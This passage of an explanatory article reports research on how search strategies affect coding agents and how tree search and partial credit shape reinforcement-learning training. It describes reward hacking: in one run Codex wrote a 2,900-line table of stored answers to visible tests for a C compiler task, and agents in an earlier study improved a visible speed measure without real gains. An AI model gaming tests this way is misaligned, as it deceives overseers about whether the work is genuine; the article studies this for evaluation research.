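For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification already requires such combinations.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Claude Code the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies. One strategy, AIDE, grows a tree of programs and extends the most promising one. Another refines a single program, and the third does the same but also saves the best version so far. No strategy was best for every agent. Codex got its highest held-out score with AIDE, while OpenCode had its largest gap.

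Longer search did not close the gap, which suggests that unfinished work was not its only cause. The average gap over the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout and rose late in the search for Codex and Claude Code. The gap at the 90th percentile, where the worst tenth of runs begins, also persisted and often widened.

In one run, for example, the task was to write a C compiler. AIDE had already found a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. Codex then produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. AIDE selected the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

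Every task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so a finished, genuine compiler would score at least as well as the table. The visible score was therefore misspecified somewhat differently from the nook's reward at $b = 1$. But a search that extends the highest-scoring program will work on the table long before it finishes the compiler. Adding visible tests helped only sometimes. Tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task, while broader tests widened it by 25 points on the compiler.

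Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, so part of the gap reflects limited skill.

In an earlier study, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The share of tasks where the agent improved the visible measure but not performance in realistic use rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of this rise is expected, because a task can count only once the agent has improved the visible measure, and longer searches do that on more tasks.

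### When partial credit does some of the search's work

Tree search can also supply training examples. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. At a 1% success rate, 16 independent attempts all fail 85% of the time.

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, branch new attempts from random points in earlier ones. If three of four attempts succeed after one step, but only one of four succeeds after an alternative step, the method credits the step with more successes. It uses only final outcomes, so there is no separate step score to exploit. The researchers avoid full MCTS because each simulation depends on earlier results, which makes the search slow on hardware built to run many attempts in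 parallel.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget*, chose the branching points with a rule like UCT's, adding a bonus where the model is uncertain and penalties for depth and tool use. They compared this with independent sampling on AIME 2025, a maths contest. They then repeated the test, giving partial credit of 0.5 for an answer within 0.01 of the right one and 0.1 for each call to a tool, such as a calculator, that returned a usable result.

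| Lead of tree search over ordinary sampling | Final outcome only | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over 32 attempts | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | 11.6 points | 5.9 points |

With partial credit, only 11% of groups had identical rewards under ordinary sampling. Hu and colleagues put the figure without partial credit at 34%, but elsewhere they report 51% to 63%. Either way, partial credit created differences between attempts that otherwise only the search would have found. The paper reports the search's leads over ordinary sampling but not the scores behind them, so it doesn't show how much ordinary sampling improved.

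Answers in this contest are whole numbers, so few wrong answers can fall within 0.01 of the right one, and most of the partial credit must have come from tool calls. An attempt could make at most five calls, worth 0.5 in total, while a correct answer earned 2 more than a wrong one. Tool calls alone therefore could not make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.
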